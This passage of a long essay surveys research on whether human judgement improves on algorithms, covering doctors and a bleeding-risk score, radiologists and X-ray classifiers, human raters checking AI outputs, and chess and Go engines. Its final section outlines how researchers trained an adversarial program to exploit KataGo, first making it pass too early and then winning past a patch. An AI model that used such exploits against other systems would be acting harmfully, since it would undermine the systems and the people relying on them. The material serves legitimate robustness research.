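The rule with the highest share of correct decisions sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need care, which no doctor would accept. Comparing only that share would make the doctors look far worse than this rule. It is fairer to compare them with the rule that admits everyone who scores above 1. That rule avoids more unnecessary stays than the doctors do and misses only slightly more of the serious cases, so the score is at least highly competitive with the doctors' judgment.

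The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. In this table, a pair is informative if swapping the two decisions would change the number of mistakes:

| Pairs compared | Informative pairs | Informative pairs the doctors got the right way round | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 (91%) | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 (95%) | below 0.001 |
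| 1,808 | 70 | 66 (94%) | below 0.001 |

The two patients in each pair had identical inputs, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row. With 1,000 pairs, the doctors got 42 of the 44 informative ones the right way round. A fair coin would do that less than once in ten billion tries. One plausible source of the doctors' advantage is that they can ask about medication. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them.

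The result is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions were related to the outcome in a way the score's inputs don't explain, but it doesn't show that the relationship is large. The other 956 pairs contributed nothing, mostly because doctors admitted nearly everyone.

The patients in each identical pair can also differ slightly, because the score puts blood measurements, blood pressure and pulse into bands, and the researchers matched patients on the bands. Two patients in the same band can have different haemoglobin levels. A doctor who reads the actual number has an advantage over the score, but a better algorithm could easily use that number too. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs, so the banding probably isn't the whole explanation.

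### Predicting an outcome or changing it

A more serious problem is that admitting a patient can affect whether the researchers record a bad outcome. Suppose doctors decided whom to admit by tossing a coin, and 42% of the patients they admitted then had urgent treatment, while only 10% of those they sent home came back, because some bleeding stops by itself. If we paired identical patients, one admitted and one sent home, only the admitted patient would have a recorded bad outcome in about 38% of pairs, and only the other patient in about 6%. The doctors would appear to be right more than six times as often as wrong, even though they used no knowledge of the patients.

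Alur and colleagues argue that the hospitals' division of labour greatly reduces this problem. The emergency doctor decides on admission, but a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides whether to treat, and the data include patients who returned. This makes the coin-tossing story less likely, but a specialist can still treat only the patients who are in the hospital. The researchers acknowledge that the test assumes the expert's judgement doesn't affect the outcome.

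That assumption clearly fails when the expert's job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, who had a computer system that flagged at-risk students. The data covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 kinds of advice. Five kinds were significantly related to students' later grades or enrolment after matching on recorded facts, and these made up about two-thirds of all advice.

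Several explanations fit such a result. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to enrol the next term, but students who ask for a schedule are usually planning to come back. Three of the five kinds of advice were associated with worse grades, either because advisers had spotted students in trouble or because the advice did harm. Schechtman and colleagues proved that records of actions and outcomes alone can't establish that an adviser used private knowledge to help. So they also read the advisers' notes, which mentioned things like money problems and family circumstances.

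The matching in this study was also loose because it used facts from when students first enrolled. An adviser could have passed the test just by looking up last term's grades, even though an algorithm could look them up too.

Imperfect pairs cause false positives even when the list of inputs is right. If one patient's pulse is slightly faster than the other's, doctors may be slightly more likely to admit her, and she may also be slightly more likely to need care. Alur and colleagues worked out how much damage this can do. With L pairs, it adds at most

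1 − (1 − ε)^L

to the chance of a false positive, where ε is the largest gap in any pair between one half and the true probability of a swap. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time could give them more than 14% of the time. Nobody can observe ε directly, because it depends on how the doctors decide. For the bleeding patients this hardly matters, since the first 1,000 pairs matched exactly on the inputs used.

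### Groups that no model can split

Exact pairs run out quickly as an algorithm gets more inputs, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replaced pairs with larger groups. They begin by choosing a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, or eight particular X-ray classifiers. They then divide the cases into groups within which none of these models can predict the outcome. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if every model f in the class satisfies

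|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, and α is a small number. The models may reveal that 80% of the patients in a group are ill, but not which 80%.

The next step is to fit the expert's judgement to the outcomes separately in each group. In an invented group of 100 patients, 80 are ill. None of the models can do better than predicting "ill" for everyone, which is right 80 times. A doctor says "ill" for 60 patients and is right in 54 cases, and says "healthy" for the other 40 and is right in only 14. Letting her override the model would cut correct answers from 80 to 68. But her answers are informative, because 90% of the patients she calls ill are ill, compared with 65% of those she calls healthy. Using those two probabilities instead of 80% for everyone lowers the mean squared error from 0.160 to 0.145.

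The paper's main theorem guarantees a gain of this kind. In every group, the fitted judgement satisfies

error of fitted judgement + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α,

where both errors are mean squared errors. The number 4 comes from a simple fact about regression. Fitting a straight line to the expert's judgements reduces the squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of her judgements. If those judgements lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)². The term 2α allows for whatever slight predictive power the models still have inside the group. In the example, the covariance is 0.06, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of 0.0144, and the actual reduction is 0.015.

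The no-free-lunch theorem is not an obstacle here, because the rule is fitted to each group's record of judgements and outcomes rather than fixed in advance. If the expert's judgement has no covariance with the outcome in some group, the fitted line is flat and her judgement doesn't change the prediction. As with k*, the organisation should still check the gain on new cases.

### Eight models and three radiologists

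The 2024 paper tried this on diagnoses of atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, from 500 chest X-rays. The class of models was eight classifiers from a public competition's leaderboard. Three radiologists made the human judgements, and the majority vote of five others was treated as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well.

The method found a group of 148 X-rays, or 29.6%, for which every model predicted atelectasis. In this group, all three radiologists scored higher than the models on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes. The models scored zero because they gave the same answer for every X-ray in the group. The paper's claim that human judgement can improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients is based on this result.

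Counting answers makes the improvement look smaller. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 didn't, so the models were right 106 times:

| Radiologist | Times they rejected the models' answer | Right | Wrong | Correct answers in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 35 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Second | 49 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Third | 15 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

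If the hospital had let these radiologists override the models in this group, two would have gained one correct answer each and the third would have lost nine. Their objections were still informative. When the first radiologist agreed with the models, the patient had atelectasis 79% of the time, compared with 49% when the radiologist disagreed. Using those probabilities would reduce the squared error in the group by about 8%, and using the corresponding probabilities for either of the other two radiologists would reduce it by about 4%. Both estimates are slightly too high because they come from the same cases as the probabilities.

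The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so any advantage came from the image and not from meeting the patient. Part of it may come from habits they share with the five radiologists whose vote set the correct answers, a problem the four-condition X-ray experiment also had. The comparison uses the models' yes-or-no answers, although image classifiers normally produce a probability first. A model that gave its answer a 95% probability for some of the 148 and 55% for others might have separated them without human help.

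Results were similar for two of the four other conditions, and the remaining two had too few cases to tell. The researchers point out that models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, which may be why a human opinion is most useful where all the models agree.

### How much the doctors' decisions were worth

A significant test result doesn't guarantee a useful improvement in predictions. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) divided the bleeding patients into seven groups that no decision tree with up to three levels of questions could split further. Within these groups, doctors' decisions were still related to the outcome. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

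The groups can also help a hospital decide which patients need a doctor's judgement. One policy leaves one group to doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of bad outcomes and unnecessarily admits 53.6% of other patients, compared with 77% for the doctors. Dividing the work adds little to this result, since admitting everyone with a score above 2 catches 97% of bad outcomes and admits 57% of the others. The researchers also evaluated 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so this one's results may partly reflect luck. It still misses more bad outcomes than guidelines allow, which call for catching at least 99%.

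### When the doctors fail the test

A negative result could also mean only that the test used too few pairs. The bleeding test fell short of the usual 5% threshold with 100 pairs, but 250 pairs from the same patients already gave strong evidence that the doctors knew something the algorithm didn't. Anyone who stopped at 100 might have concluded that they knew nothing extra. Informative pairs are even scarcer when experts nearly always make the same decision or when the outcome is rare.

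The test also covers only recorded judgements. An emergency doctor may be very worried about one patient and only mildly worried about another, but if she admits both, her decisions are identical. Asking her for a probability would preserve the difference. Einhorn's pathologists would probably have failed such a test on their overall severity ratings, which were nearly worthless, even though their ratings of individual features passed.

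When a doctor gives her judgement may also matter. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested the reverse case, using language models to improve forecasts that came mostly from prediction markets and human crowds. On 4,974 questions, the best of four language models had a squared error about 25% higher than the existing forecasts, yet adding the models reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35%. When a language model saw the existing forecast before giving its own, it added about half as much value. Doctors who see the AI's score first may also add less.

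### Models that read more

A positive result means that experts know something that a particular set of inputs or class of models doesn't capture. The result can disappear when the inputs or the models become richer. The score for bleeding patients has nine inputs and dates from 2000, while a present-day language model could use everything in the patient's file. If the file includes the patient's use of blood thinners, doctors no longer have an advantage from knowing about it.

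Doctors' notes contain information that other hospital data lack. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), adding notes to a risk model improved its AUC by about 2.3% for predicting death and 3.0% for predicting readmission. In *ComplLLM* (2026), Guo, Hartline and colleagues trained a language model to read radiology reports and pick out only the findings that an image model's score didn't already reflect. Both methods add what doctors have written down to the model's inputs, so asking those doctors for a prediction adds less.

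A theoretical paper, *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024), suggests that this kind of breadth usually leads to greater accuracy. It compares an algorithm that sees many fixed facts about everyone with a human who sees fewer facts but can choose the most relevant ones for each person. If nobody knows in advance which unusual facts matter, the algorithm is more accurate once there are enough facts. When it sees 90% of them and the human sees 10%, 14 facts can be enough. The result can fail when only a few facts matter and the human can learn them all. The model also leaves out anything that only the human can find out. And it treats the human and the algorithm as alternatives, so it doesn't rule out the human improving the algorithm.

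Some evidence suggests that doctors still add something to image models, at least fairly simple ones. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated residual value, under another name: how much better the best possible use of two sources would be than the best use of one. They compared radiologists' written reports with five image models at predicting heart trouble. Blood tests determined the correct answers, so the radiologists couldn't benefit from sharing a panel's opinions. The reports contained useful information that all five models lacked, and vice versa. But the researchers had fine-tuned the models on only about 12,000 X-rays, and a radiologist's report may reflect what the treating doctor said about the patient.

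A hospital could test doctors against a language model that reads the full notes by matching patients on the model's prediction instead of on nine inputs. Alur and colleagues describe this version of the test, which shows only whether doctors add something to that particular model. The hospital would have to give the model only notes written before the decision, since a note such as "admit for observation" contains the doctor's judgement. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) already restricts its model to what staff had documented by the time of the prediction. Even if the doctors failed the test, the hospital would still need someone to ask patients about blood thinners and write down the answers.

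## People and AI models checking the output of AI

AI companies pay people to judge whether a model's answers are accurate or safe, and use these ratings to train and evaluate models. AI models can now do much of this rating, often more accurately than the people the companies hire. A doctor can get more information by questioning the patient, but a human rater works from text the AI can also read, so people can improve on the AI's ratings mainly by noticing or looking up something it missed.

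Three linked studies, all involving the researcher Rishub Jain, tested whether human raters still add anything.

### Giving people the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

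The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that the researchers had trained to search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, an online recruitment site. They could search the web too, but the researchers hadn't selected them for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received five or six human ratings on average.

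The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority about 80.6%, so giving people the final say on everything would have lost seven points. Jain and colleagues gave them the final say only where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The figures for the other sentences follow from the published ones:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
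| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

This combination was correct on 89.3% of the sentences. It got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone, a statistically significant gain of 1.6 percentage points.

In a later round, individual raters working without help correctly judged about 71% of the doubtful sentences that the AI got right and 62% of those it got wrong. When a rater disagreed with the AI about a doubtful sentence, the rater was therefore right roughly 58% of the time, which is more than the half needed for overrides to improve the result. On the confident sentences, when the majority of raters disagreed with the AI, the majority was usually wrong.

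The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result. But the combination also beat the AI at other thresholds below 74%, and it scored 90.3% when the researchers later collected new ratings and kept the 62% threshold. Those ratings covered the same sentences, so the threshold still needs to be tested on new sentences.

It is less clear what information the raters had that the AI lacked. The AI had only short extracts from web pages, while the raters could open the full pages. If that explains their advantage, a developer could remove it by giving the AI whole pages. The raters may also have shared some habits with the fact-checkers who set the correct answers, as the radiologists may have with the expert panel.

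### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested nine ways of showing raters the AI's work on the sentences it was unsure about. Different groups saw different combinations of its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The table compares two of these displays with no help. The figure of 45% is an estimate from the other numbers in its row:

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
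| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

When raters saw the AI's verdict, they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. Seeing only the quotations let raters use what the AI had found without adopting its conclusion. This helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

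Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI's verdicts. A display of two opposing AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided this overreliance but didn't help raters even when the AI was right. The display was long, and raters may have ignored it.

The evidence for the quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. With nine displays to compare, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that luck alone would make at least one differ this much from no help. The researchers ran a larger follow-up, in which the majority answer among raters who saw the quotations was right for 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Using these answers raised the combined score to 91.3%, from 89.3% in the first round. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some raters had practised.

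Practice made raters without help more accurate, raising their average from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences by a third round. On the doubtful sentences, practised individuals scored 74.1% without help, almost as much as the 75.1% that individuals had scored with the quotations in the follow-up. Much of the apparent gain from the quotations may therefore have come from practice.

In that third round, the combination scored 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw the quotations, so the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The full display, with verdict and confidence, now lowered individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the combined score to 88.9%. An organisation that had tested its displays only on beginners would have chosen one that its experienced raters didn't need.

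### Smaller gains on other tasks

Fact-checking suits people who have a search engine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a broader mix of tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles, long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people from Prolific gave the human answers.

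On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, or about four more questions than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size would detect such a small effect only 5.4% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. The result is compatible with no gain or with one large enough to be useful.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of the three studies, with 3,957 questions, 416 raters and two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each AI answer was the most common of five attempts, and each human answer was the most common among three raters.

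Sonnet was right about 65.3% of the questions and the human committees about 62.5%. The scores are close partly because the researchers looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70% and rejected several on which AI was already close to perfect. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gave one would therefore bring accuracy to 78.0%, the oracle ceiling for routing questions between them.

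Routing recovered very little of that gap. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with AI. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average outcome was 0.3 points below the better single source.

That average uses a demanding standard, because on some datasets the better single source was the human committee. A rule could beat the AI there and still count as a failure. To find out whether people can improve on the AI, the AI is the right comparison, and a simple rule did beat it on the questions held back for testing. The rule followed the three raters only if they agreed with one another more than the AI's five answers did:

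| Combination | AI alone | Human committee | Combined | Oracle ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet and people | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 79.1% |
| Gemini and people | 64.9% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 78.1% |

Both gains were about 0.9 points, and their 95% intervals exclude zero. With Gemini, the rule corrected 86 of the 418 AI errors that people could have corrected. The net gain was about 28 answers, so the rule must also have replaced nearly 60 correct answers with wrong ones.

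The gains in the three studies don't form a trend, because the tasks, the models, the raters' practice and the way of measuring confidence all changed from one study to the next. Most raters had no specialist training, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts might do much better on questions that need their knowledge. The "unassisted" answers also weren't always free of AI, since Xu's raters could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, and Shi's instructions clearly ruled out outside help for only one dataset.

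### How much of an oracle ceiling is luck

A gap of 12.7 points between an AI and the oracle ceiling need not reflect a large store of unused human knowledge. If two people independently guess the result of a fair coin toss, each will be right half the time, and at least one will be right 75% of the time. The ceiling is therefore 25 points above either person's accuracy, although neither knows anything about the result and no rule for choosing between their guesses could beat 50%.

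Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, makes the same distinction for language models, whose answers to a question can vary from one attempt to the next. If source m has probability pₘ of answering a question correctly, the best that anyone can do by committing to one source in advance is the largest pₘ. If the sources err independently, the chance that at least one is right is

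1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

for two sources, which is higher unless one of them is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. For the coin, the two figures are 50% and 75%.

Real gaps usually mix luck with knowledge. Here is an invented set of 100 yes-or-no questions in which anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses:

| Who knows the answer | Questions | AI right | Rater right | At least one right |
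| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the rater | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 80 | 95 |

The oracle ceiling is ten points above the AI's score of 85. A router that could identify the ten questions only the rater could answer would get 90 right, so five of the ten points come from knowledge and five from luck. A router that couldn't identify those questions would do best to follow the AI every time and get 85. Only the five points from knowledge count against the AI's efficiency, because someone could secure them before seeing the answers.

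The ceiling in Shi's study can't by itself show that the raters knew anything. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, pairing Sonnet with a coin would have produced a ceiling of about 83%, higher than the raters' 78%. A better test is whether Sonnet was wrong more often when the raters disagreed with it. If every question had two possible answers, the published figures would mean that Sonnet was right 69% of the time when the committee agreed with it and 55% when it disagreed. Some questions had more than two, which would only widen this gap. With a coin in place of the committee, Sonnet would be right equally often in both cases.

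So the committees' answers carried information about Sonnet's errors, although reversing Sonnet's answer at every disagreement would have lowered its score. Part of this information may be trivial, because people and AI probably agreed more often on the easier datasets, and an organisation could identify those from the AI's own record.

The correlation between errors was 0.41 between people and the models, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Low correlation alone proves little, since answers chosen by coin flip would have errors uncorrelated with anyone's. But the committees were almost exactly as accurate as Gemini on the test questions, so more guessing doesn't explain their lower correlation. On seven of the eight datasets, people also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. These raters therefore seem to have been a better source of second opinions on Sonnet's answers than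 another model of similar accuracy.

Researchers could estimate how much of a ceiling is due to luck by checking it against a separate set of answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this with two small language models. For each science problem, an oracle chose how many attempts the model should make before taking a majority vote, which put the ceiling 14 points above a single attempt for one model and 17 for the other. When the researchers chose the number using half of the recorded attempts and scored it on the other half, the ceilings fell by 2.2 and 2.6 points. A similar check on human raters would use a second committee. If the second committee did no better than chance on the questions where the first had corrected the AI, the first had probably been lucky.

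### Little to find, or poor signals

When routers recover so little of a gap, the gap may contain almost nothing predictable, or the routers may be using the wrong signals. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) explains why a router's failure doesn't show which is the case. It distinguishes the gap to the oracle, the best possible gain from a given signal, and the gain that a particular router achieves. A wide gap doesn't show that the signal contains anything useful, and a router that gains nothing may have failed to extract useful information that is there.

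They studied choices among eight language models, with no people involved. The best practical router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The simple rule in Shi's study recovered about 7%, so weak routing isn't limited to combinations of people and AI. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that many of 21 methods for choosing among models reached similar accuracy, far below the oracle. It suggests that routers need more information than the question provides, such as a model's confidence in its first attempt. Shi's routers already had confidence scores from finished answers, so this extra information isn't always enough.

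Some evidence suggests that there was little to find. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements in their data and noticed sensible patterns. For example, people did better on questions that a single web search could answer, and AI did better on questions that required several facts. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for a language model that decided who should answer each new question. The patterns were of no general use in the new data. Across eight datasets, this method averaged about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

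The confidence signals were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's and Gemini's stated confidence had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68, and agreement among the human raters had an AUC of 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. In Xu's study, GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUC of 0.81 on a sample from all the tasks but only about 0.50 on the tasks of spotting suspicious behaviour. Even the 0.81 may overstate how well its confidence identifies wrong answers within a dataset, because an AI that is merely more confident on easy datasets will score well on a mixture of datasets.

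Better signals may be possible. Shi and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, each of several hundred questions five times. The correctness of four answers predicted the correctness of the fifth with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the two main confidence signals. This check requires the correct answers, so it can't be used for routing. But it shows that many of the model's errors were consistently tied to the question rather than due to chance, and that the signals missed many of these errors.

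Predicting the AI's errors is not enough, because a question that confuses the AI may confuse people too. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. In a set of questions about different cultures, people won 33 of the disagreements on such questions and Sonnet won 17. In a set of reasoning puzzles, people won 11 and Sonnet won 17. A router that sent all such questions to people would have gained on the first set and lost on the second.

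Each of the same cultural questions listed several statements to mark true or false. The number of statements the model marked as true was a much stronger signal of whether to follow the model or people, but the tested routers didn't use it. When Gemini marked more than one as true and people disagreed with it, people were right 187 times and Gemini 37. When it marked exactly one and people disagreed, Gemini was right 117 times and people 12. Following people whenever Gemini marked more than one, and Gemini otherwise, would have produced 150 more correct answers than Gemini alone on 1,227 questions, a gain of about 12 points. The same rule would have added about six points with Sonnet.

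Luck can hardly explain counts this lopsided, even though the researchers found the pattern after seeing the results. The AI's errors were predictable from its own output, so it wasn't efficient relative to anyone who had noticed the pattern. But correcting these errors may not require people to check the output. Exactly one statement was true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions, and a developer who knew this could tell the AI to mark only its best candidate. The raters would have residual value only if they still improved the results after that change.

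Poor signals seem to explain at least part of the weak results. The clearest success came from Jain and colleagues, whose AI's confidence score tracked its accuracy fairly closely. Their raters also had less difficulty than the AI with sentences on which its confidence was low. Where both conditions hold, people can improve on a more accurate AI. But none of the three studies shows that most of the gap to the oracle can be closed. A coin example with real questions mixed in would produce much the same results.

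### When help makes people repeat the AI's errors

Instead of choosing between finished answers, an organisation can try to make its raters better. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with a short reason for each, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. The accuracies on questions that the AI got right are estimates from the published figures:

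| Human committees in Shi and colleagues | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| Smaller parts from Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

Gemini's help raised the raters' score in the last column by two points, but they became more accurate only where the AI was already right, and much less accurate where it needed correcting. With Sonnet's help, the share of questions on which people could correct the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the oracle ceiling fell from 78% to about 72%.

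The researchers didn't assign raters to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall. On two datasets, the AI that helped the raters also had no web search, while the AI in the comparison did. Xu and colleagues found a milder pattern when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second change could have been due to chance. Still, when the AI was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

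Such help can hide what raters could have contributed on their own, as automation bias can with doctors, and routing can't recover the answers they would have given. In Shi's study, people who had Gemini's help were also more confident, so the router used their answers more often. The combination was 0.5 points less accurate than one using people who had no help, although the 95% interval ran from 1.7 points worse to 0.6 better. Shi and colleagues suggest collecting raters' own answers first, or showing them evidence without the AI's verdict, and testing both methods on cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

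## Chess and Go engines: when no ordinary override helps

A chess player has no information that a chess engine lacks, since the whole board and the rules are available to both, whereas a person checking an AI's facts can open a web page that the AI never read. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody needs a panel of experts to decide who was right. Strong players have also spent decades looking for moves that engines miss. If people still can't improve on an engine, it is more reasonable to conclude that they have nothing to add than it would be in medicine or sales.

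### Chess players with engines

People could once add something to an engine's play. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help they like. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compares 850 performances from eight large freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. It evaluates both sets using Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, 85 came from freestyle players. In a ranking by average size of error, however, freestyle players took slightly fewer than half of the top places. The engines did best on that measure in a series of test matches that gave them more thinking time than the freestyle players had.

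Teams of people and engines probably had an edge over engines with similar thinking time. The comparison doesn't show how much of that edge came from the people, because a team could also run several engines at once and compare their suggestions.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. CCLA, the American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals. The share of drawn games rose steeply as engines improved:

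| Final | Years | Games drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

One player lowered the last figure by losing 13 of his 16 games. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, the other players drew 116 of their 120 games against one another. Ten players shared the title in the 33rd final, which ended in 2025.

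Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he could still win by out-researching his opponents until engines based on neural networks became widespread. But the share of draws suggests that the human contribution had been shrinking for longer, since it passed 80% in a final that began in 2010.

Draws are imperfect evidence, though. Both sides have engines, so a draw shows only that neither player added enough to win. Near-perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway, in which case a player could improve on the engine's moves without changing any results. A cleaner test would match human-engine teams against an engine running alone with the same hardware and time.

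Some players also seem to have kept an edge for a long time. Aleksandr Dronov won the 22nd, 27th and 29th finals, which is hard to attribute entirely to luck. By the 29th, which ended in 2018, his margin was thin. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* shows that he took the title with three wins and 13 draws. He may have had better ideas than his rivals, or just more patience and a faster computer.

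### What a strong player can still contribute

Edwards describes a game in which he judged a position better than the engines of the time. A book recommended castling on move 21, and engines rated the move highly because it left White a pawn ahead. But the extra pawn was worthless, because Black could block the dark squares and never lose. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The engines had overrated a recognisable type of position, and a person who understood blockades could predict the error.

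More often, the player contributes by deciding what the engine should examine. Leonardo Ljubicic, who won the 28th final, told an interviewer that success depended on having the time and patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (reported in The Washington Times, 2016). ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an article promoting a 2018 collection of games, likewise describes opening research as joint work between person and engine.

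Players may also know something that isn't on the board. In the 32nd final, Edwards picked an opening that his opponent, Sergey Osipov, had previously handled inaccurately. He then manoeuvred for nearly 40 moves to make Osipov advance one pawn. He believed he could force the pawn forward again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He tried another plan and drew. Edwards thinks such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

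On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes chess programs using a second form of efficiency, which concerns choices instead of estimates. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well as the best one you can think of, so a program can be efficient relative to one player but not another. He says an ordinary person should regard a modern chess program as efficient in this sense. If it makes a move she didn't expect, she should assume that the move is very strong or that the one she had in mind was surprisingly bad.

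He makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think, and he doesn't believe that every engine move that looks like a mistake is actually good. Edwards's rook move illustrates why the exception was needed. The recent finals suggest that it now rarely applies in chess.

### A beginner's mistake by a superhuman program

In Go, people found a much larger exception. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

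Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and while choosing its moves it could check how KataGo's network would respond. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary against the protected version. It also beat the ordinary version, even when KataGo searched deeply before each move:

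| KataGo's search per move, in visits (steps of look-ahead) | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary is poor at Go. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

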